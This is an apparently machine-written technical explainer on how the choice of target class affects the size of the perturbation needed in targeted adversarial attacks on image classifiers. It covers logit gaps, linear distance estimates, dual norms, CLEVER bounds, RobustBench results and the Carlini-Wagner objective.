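# Choosing target classes for targeted adversarial examples: perturbation cost and output-space distance

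## Adversarial examples, target classes and the two distances

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case. The network GoogLeNet correctly classifies a photograph as a panda, but classifies it as a gibbon, with high confidence, once a noise pattern is added that is so faint the printed figure has to amplify it.

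The target class is the particular wrong answer an attacker wants the classifier to give, such as "gibbon". An attacker who would accept any wrong answer still has to choose a class to push the image towards, or let an algorithm choose one. The choice matters because some classes can be reached with a much smaller change to the image than others, and the classifier's scores only imperfectly predict which ones.

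### From an image to a score for each class

A digital image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels makes 3,072 of them. The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $Z_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ on image $x$, its probability is

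$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

For example, a three-class classifier might give a photograph of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for frog, which softmax converts to probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Dog is the runner-up class and frog the least likely class. The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Here, a difference of 1 makes cat about 2.7 times as probable as dog. Ranking the wrong classes by logit therefore gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

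### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Let $C(x)$ be the class that the classifier outputs for an image $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the usual definitions, in which an untargeted attack looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ with $C(x') \neq y$, while a targeted attack fixes a class $t \neq y$ in advance and looks for $C(x') = t$. Both attacks usually adjust the pixels to change a loss, which measures how badly the output fits a given label. According to the same paper, the targeted attack lowers the loss for the label $t$, while the untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, which moves the image away from its class without specifying a new one.

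Many untargeted attacks push toward a particular class at every step, though that class can change from one step to the next. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), a paper on attackers who can only query a model, describes the margin loss, which compares the true class with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The paper calls that class the "nearest competitor", but the class is nearest in the model's outputs and not necessarily in pixels.

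Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left untargeted attacks out of their study. They regarded an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to run a targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the closest result. On this view, an untargeted attack still involves a choice of target class, but the choice is implicit.

### What a budget of 8/255 means

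"Close" needs a measure. Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the change to the image, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most work uses one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is straight-line distance and combines the changes over the whole image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. In Carlini and Wagner's example, turning one pixel of a greyscale picture from black to white gives a change of size 1 in both norms. When small changes are spread over thousands of pixels, the L2 norm is much larger than the L-infinity norm.

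Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows each value to change by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. It does not limit how many values change. If all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 picture change by the full 8 steps, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74. A common L2 budget for pictures of that size is 0.5, and an attacker could in principle use all of it on one colour value, shifting it by half its range. The size of a change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, and the class that needs the smallest change in one norm may not be the one that needs the smallest in the other. Neither norm matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

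### The two distances

Let $c$ be the class that the classifier outputs on the unchanged image, its current class. For any other class $t$ there are two quantities to compare:

$$\text{logit gap: } g_t(x) = Z_c(x) - Z_t(x)$$

$$\text{perturbation cost: } d_t(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) = t\}$$

The logit gap is a distance in output space that anyone with access to the logits can compute from one run of the model. The perturbation cost is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to the image that makes the model output $t$. Finding it requires a search over images, and a successful attack gives only an upper bound on it. The smallest logit gap over all other classes is the logit margin, and the smallest perturbation cost over those classes is the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model output any other class.

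A target class with a smaller logit gap can require a larger perturbation. In the cat example, the gap is 1 for dog and 3 for frog. Suppose the most efficient pixel change for each target closes the gap to dog by 0.5 per unit of L2 distance and the gap to frog by 3. If those rates stay constant, reaching dog takes a perturbation of 2 units and reaching frog takes only 1. The gap is measured at the starting image, but the size of the perturbation also depends on how fast the logits change as the pixels change.

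Overtaking the original class may not be enough, because the target must also beat every other class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates cases in which the model's region for the original class does not touch its region for a low-ranking target, because other classes lie between them. More generally, the paper notes that targeted examples usually lie farther from the original image than untargeted ones.

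Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how the size of the change needed varies with the target class. They used three image collections with 10 to 30 classes, each at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For each target class, they took every image that neither belonged to that class nor already received its label, and changed it in small steps until the model output the target. Some targets needed substantially larger changes than others. Targeted attacks also needed larger changes than untargeted ones throughout, although the absolute difference shrank as resolution rose. No pairing of original class and target was practically impossible to achieve.

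They also prove that, for images with very many pixels, the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen target class becomes negligible relative to the total perturbation. The proof assumes that every class occupies at least a fixed share of the space of possible images, and that the real images of a class are not too concentrated in a small part of that space. Their own measurements count against the second assumption, because the volume that each image class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. This makes bounds of this kind uninformative at realistic perturbation sizes. The experiments are better evidence. They establish that some target classes require larger perturbations than others, but not whether the logits predict these differences.

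### Rules for picking a target

Attackers and evaluators use six main rules to choose a target class. One requires the gradient of a logit, which is a list of how fast the logit changes with each pixel value.

| Rule | Class that the attack aims at | What the choice requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own goal | The class whose output serves the attacker | Nothing from the model |
| Random class | Any wrong class, with equal chances | Nothing from the model |
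| Least likely class | The class with the lowest probability on the unchanged image | One run of the model |
| Runner-up or top few | The wrong classes with the highest logits | One run of the model |
| Easiest after trying all | The class that needed the smallest change | A full attack on every wrong class |
| Smallest linear distance estimate | The class with the smallest logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients | One run plus gradients for the candidate classes |

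Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target class, the easiest class and the hardest class, which they called the average, best and worst case. Trying every class took too much computation on a dataset with 1,000 classes, so there they sampled 100 targets and used the easiest and hardest of those. They also noted that in the best case, if a model classifies 80% of images correctly, the other 20% need no change, which lowers the average perturbation size.

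The rules suit different purposes. A thief who wants a face-recognition system to admit them as a particular employee has no choice of target. The least likely class makes a demanding demonstration because it has the largest logit gap by definition. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* used the second- to fifth-ranked classes to make a test progressively harder, on the expectation that difficulty grows as rank falls. This uses output distance to estimate input distance. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, object to attackers doing the same when they pick targets "naively based on the classifier's confidence levels".

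### Why evaluators need the right target

Evaluators usually fix a budget $\varepsilon$ and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and $d_t(x) > \varepsilon$ for every wrong class $t$. There are nine such distance conditions with ten classes and 999 with 1,000 classes, so an evaluator who attacks only a few classes checks only a few of them.

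In the cat example, with a budget of 1.5 units, an attack aimed at dog fails and the image is counted as robust, although a change of 1 unit would have made the model classify it as a frog. This kind of mistake always overstates robustness, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may simply have missed it. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, and weak attacks may give a bound too loose to be useful.

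How well an attacker can choose a target class depends on what they know about the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST studies this case because it tests a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may have query access, which lets them submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. Confidence scores are enough to rank the classes, whereas a label alone shows only the class the model currently predicts.

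An attacker can also train a substitute model that imitates the original, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images on the original. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. With this method, the attacker picks the target class from the substitute's logits, but the original may rank the classes differently.

The main defence in these evaluations is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the model's training data. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 robust models with conventionally trained models of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

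### Datasets and the RobustBench leaderboard

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits in 10 classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 colour images of everyday objects and animals in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, so trying every target class is hardest on this dataset.

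Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, because error-prone evaluations kept overstating how robust models were. It scores every model with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. They explain on the project's software page that they admit only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop of their own, since others often just make gradient-based attacks harder to run. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, so each entry has two figures, the AutoAttack score and the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest from any accepted evaluation.

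| Dataset and budget | Classes | Robust models | Mean AutoAttack score | Highest best-known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 10 | 98 | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 76.36% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 100 | 38 | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 1,000 | 30 | 46.69% | 59.68% |

The model counts and means come from Bunzel, and the highest scores come from RobustBench. None of the four rankings had an entry newer than 2024 when Bunzel published in July 2026. Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, at 75.28%, because *VanillaBench* ranks by AutoAttack score. RobustBench lists that model's best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, measured with an attack that replaced part of the network with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

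The undefended CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. For such a model, a better choice of target class cannot lower robust accuracy further and can only reduce the size of the change to the image. The choice affects the score of adversarially trained models, where many images survive the usual attacks and some may survive only because those attacks did not try the right target class.

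So far, the corrections on the RobustBench leaderboard that involve target choice are small. MALT, Melamed and colleagues' attack, re-ranks the target classes and runs five times faster than AutoAttack. It gives the lowest known robust accuracy for two CIFAR-100 models, lowering one from 42.67% to 42.66% and the other from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of one and six images, respectively, on a test set of 10,000. Several CIFAR-10 entries lost between 0.01 and 0.13 points when their developers added MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at the wrong classes one at a time. By comparison, one CIFAR-10 model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked the model it was based on and transferred the resulting adversarial examples. However, these corrections count only images that AutoAttack had missed, and a weaker attack with badly chosen targets could miss many more.

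## What geometry says about the cheapest target class

For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from an image to the boundary between its class and any other class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $Z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, so its gradient is the weight vector $w_i$, which is the same for every image. A neural network's gradients vary from image to image, but the linear case already explains why the runner-up class can require a large perturbation, and attackers apply the same formula to networks as an approximation.

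### The distance to one boundary

Let $v_t = w_t - w_c$ be the difference between the gradients of the target class $t$ and the current class $c$. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes the logit gap to

$$g_t(x+\delta) = g_t(x) - v_t \cdot \delta$$

The two classes tie when the gap reaches zero, so an attacker needs $v_t \cdot \delta = g_t(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $v_t \cdot \delta$ can never exceed $\|v_t\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$. Every change that closes the gap therefore satisfies

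$$\|\delta\|_2 \geq \frac{g_t(x)}{\|v_t\|_2}$$

and a change that points exactly along $v_t$ can have this minimum size. It takes the image to the boundary at a right angle, which is the shortest route to a flat surface.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set this out for any number of classes, as the basis of an attack that repeats the calculation step by step on a neural network. They describe the region where a linear classifier outputs the current class as a polyhedron, with flat faces where other classes take over. The smallest change that causes any error leads to the nearest face, and a slight overshoot (they multiplied the change by 1.02) carries the image across. With the gradients taken at the image $x$, their formula is the linear distance estimate:

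$$\hat d_t(x) = \frac{|Z_c(x) - Z_t(x)|}{\|\nabla Z_t(x) - \nabla Z_c(x)\|}$$

Melamed and colleagues compare the numerator to the distance the attack has to cover and the denominator to the attack's speed.

For example, take a classifier with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three classes with logits $A = 5$, $B = 4 + 0.5x_1$ and $C = 3 + 4x_2$. At the input (0, 0) it outputs A.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Logit gap | Norm of gradient difference | Distance to boundary with A |
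|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| B | 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0.09 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

C has twice the gap of B, but its gap closes eight times as fast, so reaching C takes a perturbation only a quarter as large. Moving to (0, 0.5) confirms this, because C then ties with A at 5 while B is still at 4.

### How the norm can reverse the order

For perturbations measured in norms other than L2, the gradient difference $v_t$ has to be measured in a different norm from the perturbation. Under an L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$, an attacker narrows the gap most by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps. Pixel $i$ then narrows the gap by $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its entry in $v_t$, and all the pixels together narrow it by $\varepsilon\|v_t\|_1$, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The size of the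 smallest L-infinity perturbation that closes the gap is therefore the gap divided by the L1 norm of $v_t$, whereas for L2 it is the gap divided by the L2 norm.

The norm in the denominator is called the dual of the norm that measures the change. The rule is older than research on adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane, in any norm, to find planes that separate two sets of data. *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (Audet, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) gives the distance with the dual norm in the denominator and traces the formula to still earlier work in other settings.

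Suppose classes D and E both have a logit gap of 1 on a four-pixel image. D's gradient difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and E's is (1.5, 0, 0, 0).

| Class | L2 norm of gradient difference | L2 cost | L1 norm of gradient difference | L-infinity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

E needs a smaller perturbation than D in L2, but D needs a smaller one in L-infinity. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount, which favours a class whose gradient difference spreads over many pixels. The effect could be large on real images. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, the L1 norm of a gradient difference can be from 1 to about 55 times its L2 norm (55 is the square root of 3,072), depending on how evenly the difference spreads. A ranking of target classes made for one norm should be checked before it is reused for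 the other.

In a real image, every colour value also has to stay between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, solved the linear problem with this limit included. In L2, the best change moves each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient difference until the pixel hits 0 or 1, and the remaining pixels move further to compensate. Suppose the gap is 1, the gradient difference is (1, 1) and the two pixels start at 0.8 and 0. Without the limit, both pixels would rise by 0.5, a change of size 0.71. With it, the brighter pixel can rise by only 0.2, so the other has to rise by 0.8 and the size grows to 0.82. The limit never reduces the change needed to reach a target, but it affects some targets more than others. In the example with A, B and C, it makes B unreachable, because $x_1$ would have to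 rise to 2.

### Logits, probabilities and rescaling

Logits and probabilities rank the classes identically, but neither ranking measures distance. If every logit in the A, B and C example triples, the gaps grow from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, and the probability of A rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The gradient differences also triple, so the distances are still 2 and 0.5. Tripling the logits does not change which one is largest, so a classifier can become much more confident without its boundaries moving.

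Adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't move any boundary either, and Hein and Andriushchenko point out that it also leaves the usual training loss unchanged. This is why the formula needs the difference between two gradients and not just the gradient of the target's logit. If we add $3x_1$ to all three logits in the example, the gradients of B and C have norms 3.5 and 5. Dividing the gaps by these norms would give 0.29 for B and 0.4 for C, which is the wrong order. The gradient differences and the true distances don't change.

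It also matters whether the attacker linearises logits or probabilities. Each probability depends on all the logits at once, and its gradient is

$$\nabla F_i = F_i\Big(\nabla Z_i - \sum_k F_k \nabla Z_k\Big)$$

In the original example, dividing the gap in probability by the norm of the difference between two such gradients gives estimated distances of about 1.8 for B and 1.0 for C. The true distances are 2 and 0.5. Part of the error comes from the curvature of softmax and part from the third class. The boundary between A and B depends only on $x_1$, but raising $x_2$ lowers the probabilities of A and B by different amounts, so under the linear approximation, moving along $x_2$ appears to bring the input closer to B.

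That calculation happens to keep the order, but tripling the logits changes it. The same method then gives about 6.6 for B and 10.9 for C, even though the classifier makes the same decisions. An attacker who can see only probabilities can avoid the problem by taking logarithms, because $\ln(F_c/F_t)$ equals the logit gap.

### When another class is in the way

The distances so far are pairwise: they compare the target with the current class and ignore all the others. To make a model with $K$ classes output $t$, the attacker has to satisfy $K-1$ conditions, one for each class that $t$ must beat. The pairwise formula keeps only the condition on the current class. Dropping conditions can lower the minimum or leave it alone, but never raise it, so for a linear classifier the pairwise distance is a lower bound on the perturbation cost:

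$$\hat d_t(x) \leq d_t(x)$$

A class can have a finite pairwise distance even when no perturbation can reach it, which makes its true distance infinite. Take one input $x$, starting at 0, and classes P, Q and R with logits $0$, $-1 + x$ and $-1 + 2x$. The classifier predicts P at the start and switches to R at $x = 0.5$. Q's logit equals P's at $x = 1$, so Q's pairwise distance is 1. But R's logit is larger than Q's whenever $x$ is positive, and P's is larger than Q's whenever $x$ is zero or negative, so the classifier never predicts Q.

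A class wins only where its score is higher than every other class's. In a linear classifier, each of these conditions restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary, and a class can never win if no point satisfies them all. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such classes, like Q, in language and translation models, which choose among tens of thousands of words or word pieces. They found them in 13 of 150 models. All 13 were translation models, and the affected tokens were rare and noisy. The problem arises when the final linear layer has many more classes than inputs, so a linear classifier with ten classes and 3,072 colour values would normally have no such class.

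A milder obstruction can occur without a shortage of inputs. Suppose classes S, T and U have logits $0$, $-1 + x_1$ and $-0.5 + x_1 - x_2$. Starting at (0, 0) in class S, the nearest point on the boundary between S and T is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. At that point, U has the highest logit, 0.5. To reach T, the attacker also has to raise $x_2$ to 0.5, which increases the L2 distance to 1.12. The L-infinity distance stays at 1 because that norm counts only the largest change.

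The lower bound is exact for the class with the smallest pairwise distance. Suppose class $j$ has a strictly smaller pairwise distance than any other class, and the image is moved by the shortest change that makes $j$'s score equal to that of the current class $c$. Any other class $k$ would need a larger change to tie with $c$, so its score is still lower than $c$'s at the new point. Classes $j$ and $c$ therefore tie for the highest score, and an arbitrarily small further change makes the classifier output $j$.

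The condition that the smallest distance is unique matters. Suppose the current class has logit $0$ and the other two have logits $-1 + x$ and $-2 + 2x$. Both equal the current class's logit at $x = 1$, but only the steeper one ever becomes strictly the largest.

For a linear classifier, the linear distance estimate always correctly identifies the target class that needs the smallest perturbation, provided there is only one such class, and the estimate for that class equals the input margin. Its ranking of the remaining classes is less reliable. The class ranked second may need a much larger perturbation than estimated, or may be impossible to reach.

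### When ranking by logit gap is correct

If all the gradient differences have the same norm, ranking target classes by logit gap gives the same order as ranking them by pairwise distance, which is the gap divided by that norm. The runner-up class then needs the smallest perturbation. For a linear classifier, the norms are equal when the weight vectors of all the other classes are equally far from the current class's weight vector in the dual norm.

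The runner-up can be the cheapest target under a weaker condition. Let $r$ be the runner-up. It has the smallest pairwise distance as long as, for every other wrong class $t$,

$$\frac{\|v_t\|}{\|v_r\|} < \frac{g_t(x)}{g_r(x)}$$

In words, the condition is that a class whose gap is $n$ times as wide as the runner-up's can be at most $n$ times as steep. C breaks this condition in the worked example because it is 8 times as steep as B, but its gap is only twice as wide. By the same reasoning, if the largest gradient-difference norm is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the runner-up's pairwise distance is at most $\kappa$ times the smallest pairwise distance. In the example, $\kappa$ is 8 and the runner-up is 4 times as far away as C.

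Training can affect how unequal the norms are. Hein and Andriushchenko added a term to the training loss that penalizes the average squared norm of the gradient difference over all pairs of classes. Squaring gives larger norms more weight, so the penalty might make the norms more equal as well as smaller, which would make the logit ranking more reliable. However, they introduced the penalty to improve robustness, and measured that rather than the order of the target classes.

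### A lower bound for neural networks

In a neural network the gradients change as the image changes, so the linear distance estimate can be too high or too low even for a single boundary. Suppose that along one input $x$ the logit gap is $1 - x - x^2$. At $x = 0$ the gap and the size of its slope are both 1, so the estimate is 1, but the gap closes faster and faster and reaches zero at 0.62. If the gap is instead $1 - x + 0.2x^2$, the estimate is again 1, but the gap does not reach zero until 1.38.

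A guaranteed bound has to allow for the steepest gradient that the attack could meet on the way. Hein and Andriushchenko start from the fact that the total change in the gap is the sum of its small changes along the straight path from $x$ to $x + \delta$. No step can close the gap faster than the largest gradient norm nearby allows. Within a radius $R$ of the image this gives

$$d_t(x) \geq \min\left\{\frac{g_t(x)}{L_t},\, R\right\} \qquad L_t = \max_{\|y-x\| \leq R} \|\nabla g_t(y)\|_*$$

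where the star marks the dual norm. $L_t$ is the local cross-Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the gap between the two classes can change inside that radius. The bound cannot exceed $R$, because $L_t$ carries no information about gradients farther away.

For the gap $1 - x - x^2$ and a radius of 1, the steepest slope has size 3 and the bound is 0.33. With a radius of 0.5, the steepest slope has size 2 and the bound rises to 0.5, closer to the true distance of 0.62. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the best radius for each image. For a linear classifier, the gradient never changes, so the bound equals the pairwise distance when the radius is large enough.

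For networks with one hidden layer, they also compared local constants with global ones, which cover every possible input. The local constants gave guarantees up to eight times as large. They expected global constants to be too coarse to be useful for deeper networks.

A guaranteed lower bound on perturbation size can rule out target classes. If an attack on one class has already succeeded with a perturbation of size 0.4, and the bound for another class is 0.5, the second class needs a larger perturbation and the evaluator can skip it. The linear distance estimate does not justify skipping a class, since the perturbation actually needed may be smaller than the estimate.

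### CLEVER's estimate of the bound

For a deep network, finding the exact maximum of the gradient norm over a ball in thousands of dimensions is impractical. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating it to compute a score called CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For each image and target class, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a radius of 5 of the image, computed the gradient norm of the logit gap at each point, and kept the largest value in each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima with an upper limit, to these values and used the fitted limit as $L_t$. The targeted score is the logit gap divided by this estimate, capped at the radius. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over the wrong classes.

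The comparison of CLEVER scores with the size of the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack covers 11 networks and three target classes per image. Each cell in the table gives the average L2 size of the attack's change, followed by the average CLEVER score.

| Network | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 / 0.134 | 0.647 / 0.299 | 0.767 / 0.357 |
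| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 / 0.144 | 0.603 / 0.439 | 0.837 / 0.617 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 0.188 / 0.123 | 0.372 / 0.146 | 0.836 / 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 / 0.599 | 0.673 / 0.597 | 1.123 / 0.620 |

In all 11 networks, the runner-up class needed the smallest change on average and the least likely class needed the largest, 1.6 to 7 times as large. Logit order therefore carries information about the size of the change needed. Even with these averages, some other class may have needed a smaller change than the runner-up on many images, and three targets per image are too few to tell.

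For the seven-layer network, the least likely class scores only 27% higher than the runner-up, although its gap is the widest by definition. The score is a gap divided by a gradient norm, so the classes with wide gaps probably also had large gradient differences, which offset much of the disadvantage. The same effect lets a small perturbation reach C in the worked example.

CLEVER scores are not always true lower bounds, because some exceed the size of a change that worked. For the network with one hidden layer, the average score for the runner-up is 0.599, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262. The average score was too high in 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network whose average scores are not too high, the scores of 15% to 25% of individual images were, depending on the target.

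In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. Rounding each pixel value to one of 255 levels before it enters a network barely changes what the network does, but it means the output changes only in jumps. The gradient is zero everywhere except at those jumps, which random sampling will almost surely miss, so CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very short, steep ramps satisfies CLEVER's assumptions but doesn't solve the problem.

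Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for people who know how their network works and can ignore the rounding step when they compute gradients. When they tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, coarser rounding of the colour values lowered the average score for the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust. They also computed CLEVER from logits, because softmax outputs can saturate and leave almost no gradient to measure.

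The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about. The estimate is still not a bound, and some of the earlier scores were too high on networks with no such masking. *On Extensions of CLEVER* also gives a version of the bound that uses the curvature of the gap as well as its slope. For the gap $1 - x - x^2$, this version gives the exact distance, about 0.62. The gain was less clear on a small CIFAR-10 network, where the average score for the least likely class was 0.051 with curvature and 0.057 without, and the attack needed a perturbation of 0.310.

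*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants. For choosing target classes, its score is better suited to ranking candidates than to ruling them out. With Weng and colleagues' settings, the score takes 512,000 gradient calculations per target, while the linear distance estimate takes one.

### How the number of pixels affects the cost of a chosen target

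The distances above belong to particular boundaries. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues approached the cost of a chosen target through volume, in the theorem by which it becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows. Suppose every class occupies at least a share $V_0$ of the space of possible images. Expanding the target's region in every direction by an L2 distance of

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

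is enough to make it fill half the space, and from there the existing argument for untargeted attacks applies. This extra distance does not depend on the number of pixels. If the average change per pixel stays fixed, however, the L2 size of the whole change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the extra distance becomes a smaller and smaller part of it.

The formula is of little use for small images. With ten classes, the smallest region can fill at most a tenth of the space, so $\varepsilon_0$ is at least 0.86, while the common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An allowance larger than the whole budget could not help an attacker choose between classes, even if real images satisfied the assumptions, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found they do not.

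In their experiments, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded, for the most robust model at each resolution. The square root of the ratio between targeted and untargeted values gives the ratio of L2 sizes:

| Image collection | Target | 64 pixels a side | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds (15 classes) | Average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
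| Vegetable seeds | Hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food (30 classes) | Average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food | Hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| AI-generated images (10 classes) | Average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| AI-generated images | Hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

A fixed target class thus needed a change about 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attack did, and the hardest class needed one about 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. The spread for a single image could be wider, because "hardest" here means hardest across all the images together.

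The ratios for the AI-generated images, where the task is to name the program that made each picture, fall and then rise again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations in very small changes. Another possible cause is that the architecture of the most robust model for this collection changed at 256 pixels and again at 400. The food images give the cleanest comparison because the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 architecture was the most robust at every resolution. Their average ratio falls steadily from 1.89 to 1.62. All the ratios may be somewhat too high because the researchers tuned the step size for untargeted attacks and kept it fixed for targeted ones.

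## Attacks that minimise input change compared with attacks that minimise an output gap

For a neural network, the linear distance estimate is only a rough guess at the size of the perturbation needed, so an attacker has to search for adversarial examples. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest input change that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the input change and moves the model's outputs as far as possible within that limit.

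### Two optimisation problems

In their untargeted forms, the two problems are

$$\text{minimum-norm: } \min_\delta \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that } \ C(x+\delta) \neq y$$

$$\text{fixed-budget: } \max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \ \text{ such that } \ \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is a loss that the attacker computes from the model's outputs. The limits on colour values apply to both. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe both as ways of settling one trade-off. Pushing the loss further gives more confident errors but larger changes, while shrinking the change gives errors that barely cross the boundary.

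A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, so an evaluator can count how many images resist the attack at every budget from one run. A fixed-budget attack returns only success or failure at one budget, so the evaluator has to run it again for each new budget.

The target class also has a different role in the two problems. In the minimum-norm problem, the best target is by definition the class that the smallest perturbation can reach. In the fixed-budget problem, any class reachable within the budget is acceptable, and the loss determines which one the search moves towards. An evaluator can also give a minimum-norm attack a target only to guide the search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) counts any misclassification from such a run as valid. If an attack aimed at frog ends in dog, its distance is a legitimate bound on the input margin, but it does not measure the smallest perturbation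 needed to reach frog.

### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner attack one target class at a time. A label changes abruptly, which gives gradient methods nothing to follow, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

$$\|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big\}$$

The L2 version squares the norm. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty is the amount by which the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is highest. Because the penalty uses the highest other logit, it also works when the strongest competing class is neither the original class nor the target.

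The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the attack hardly changes the image. If it is too large, the first steps close the gap quickly without limiting the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner ran a binary search over 20 values of $c$, with 10,000 gradient steps for each, to find the smallest value that worked. The resulting change was within 5% of the best over all values of $c$ in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

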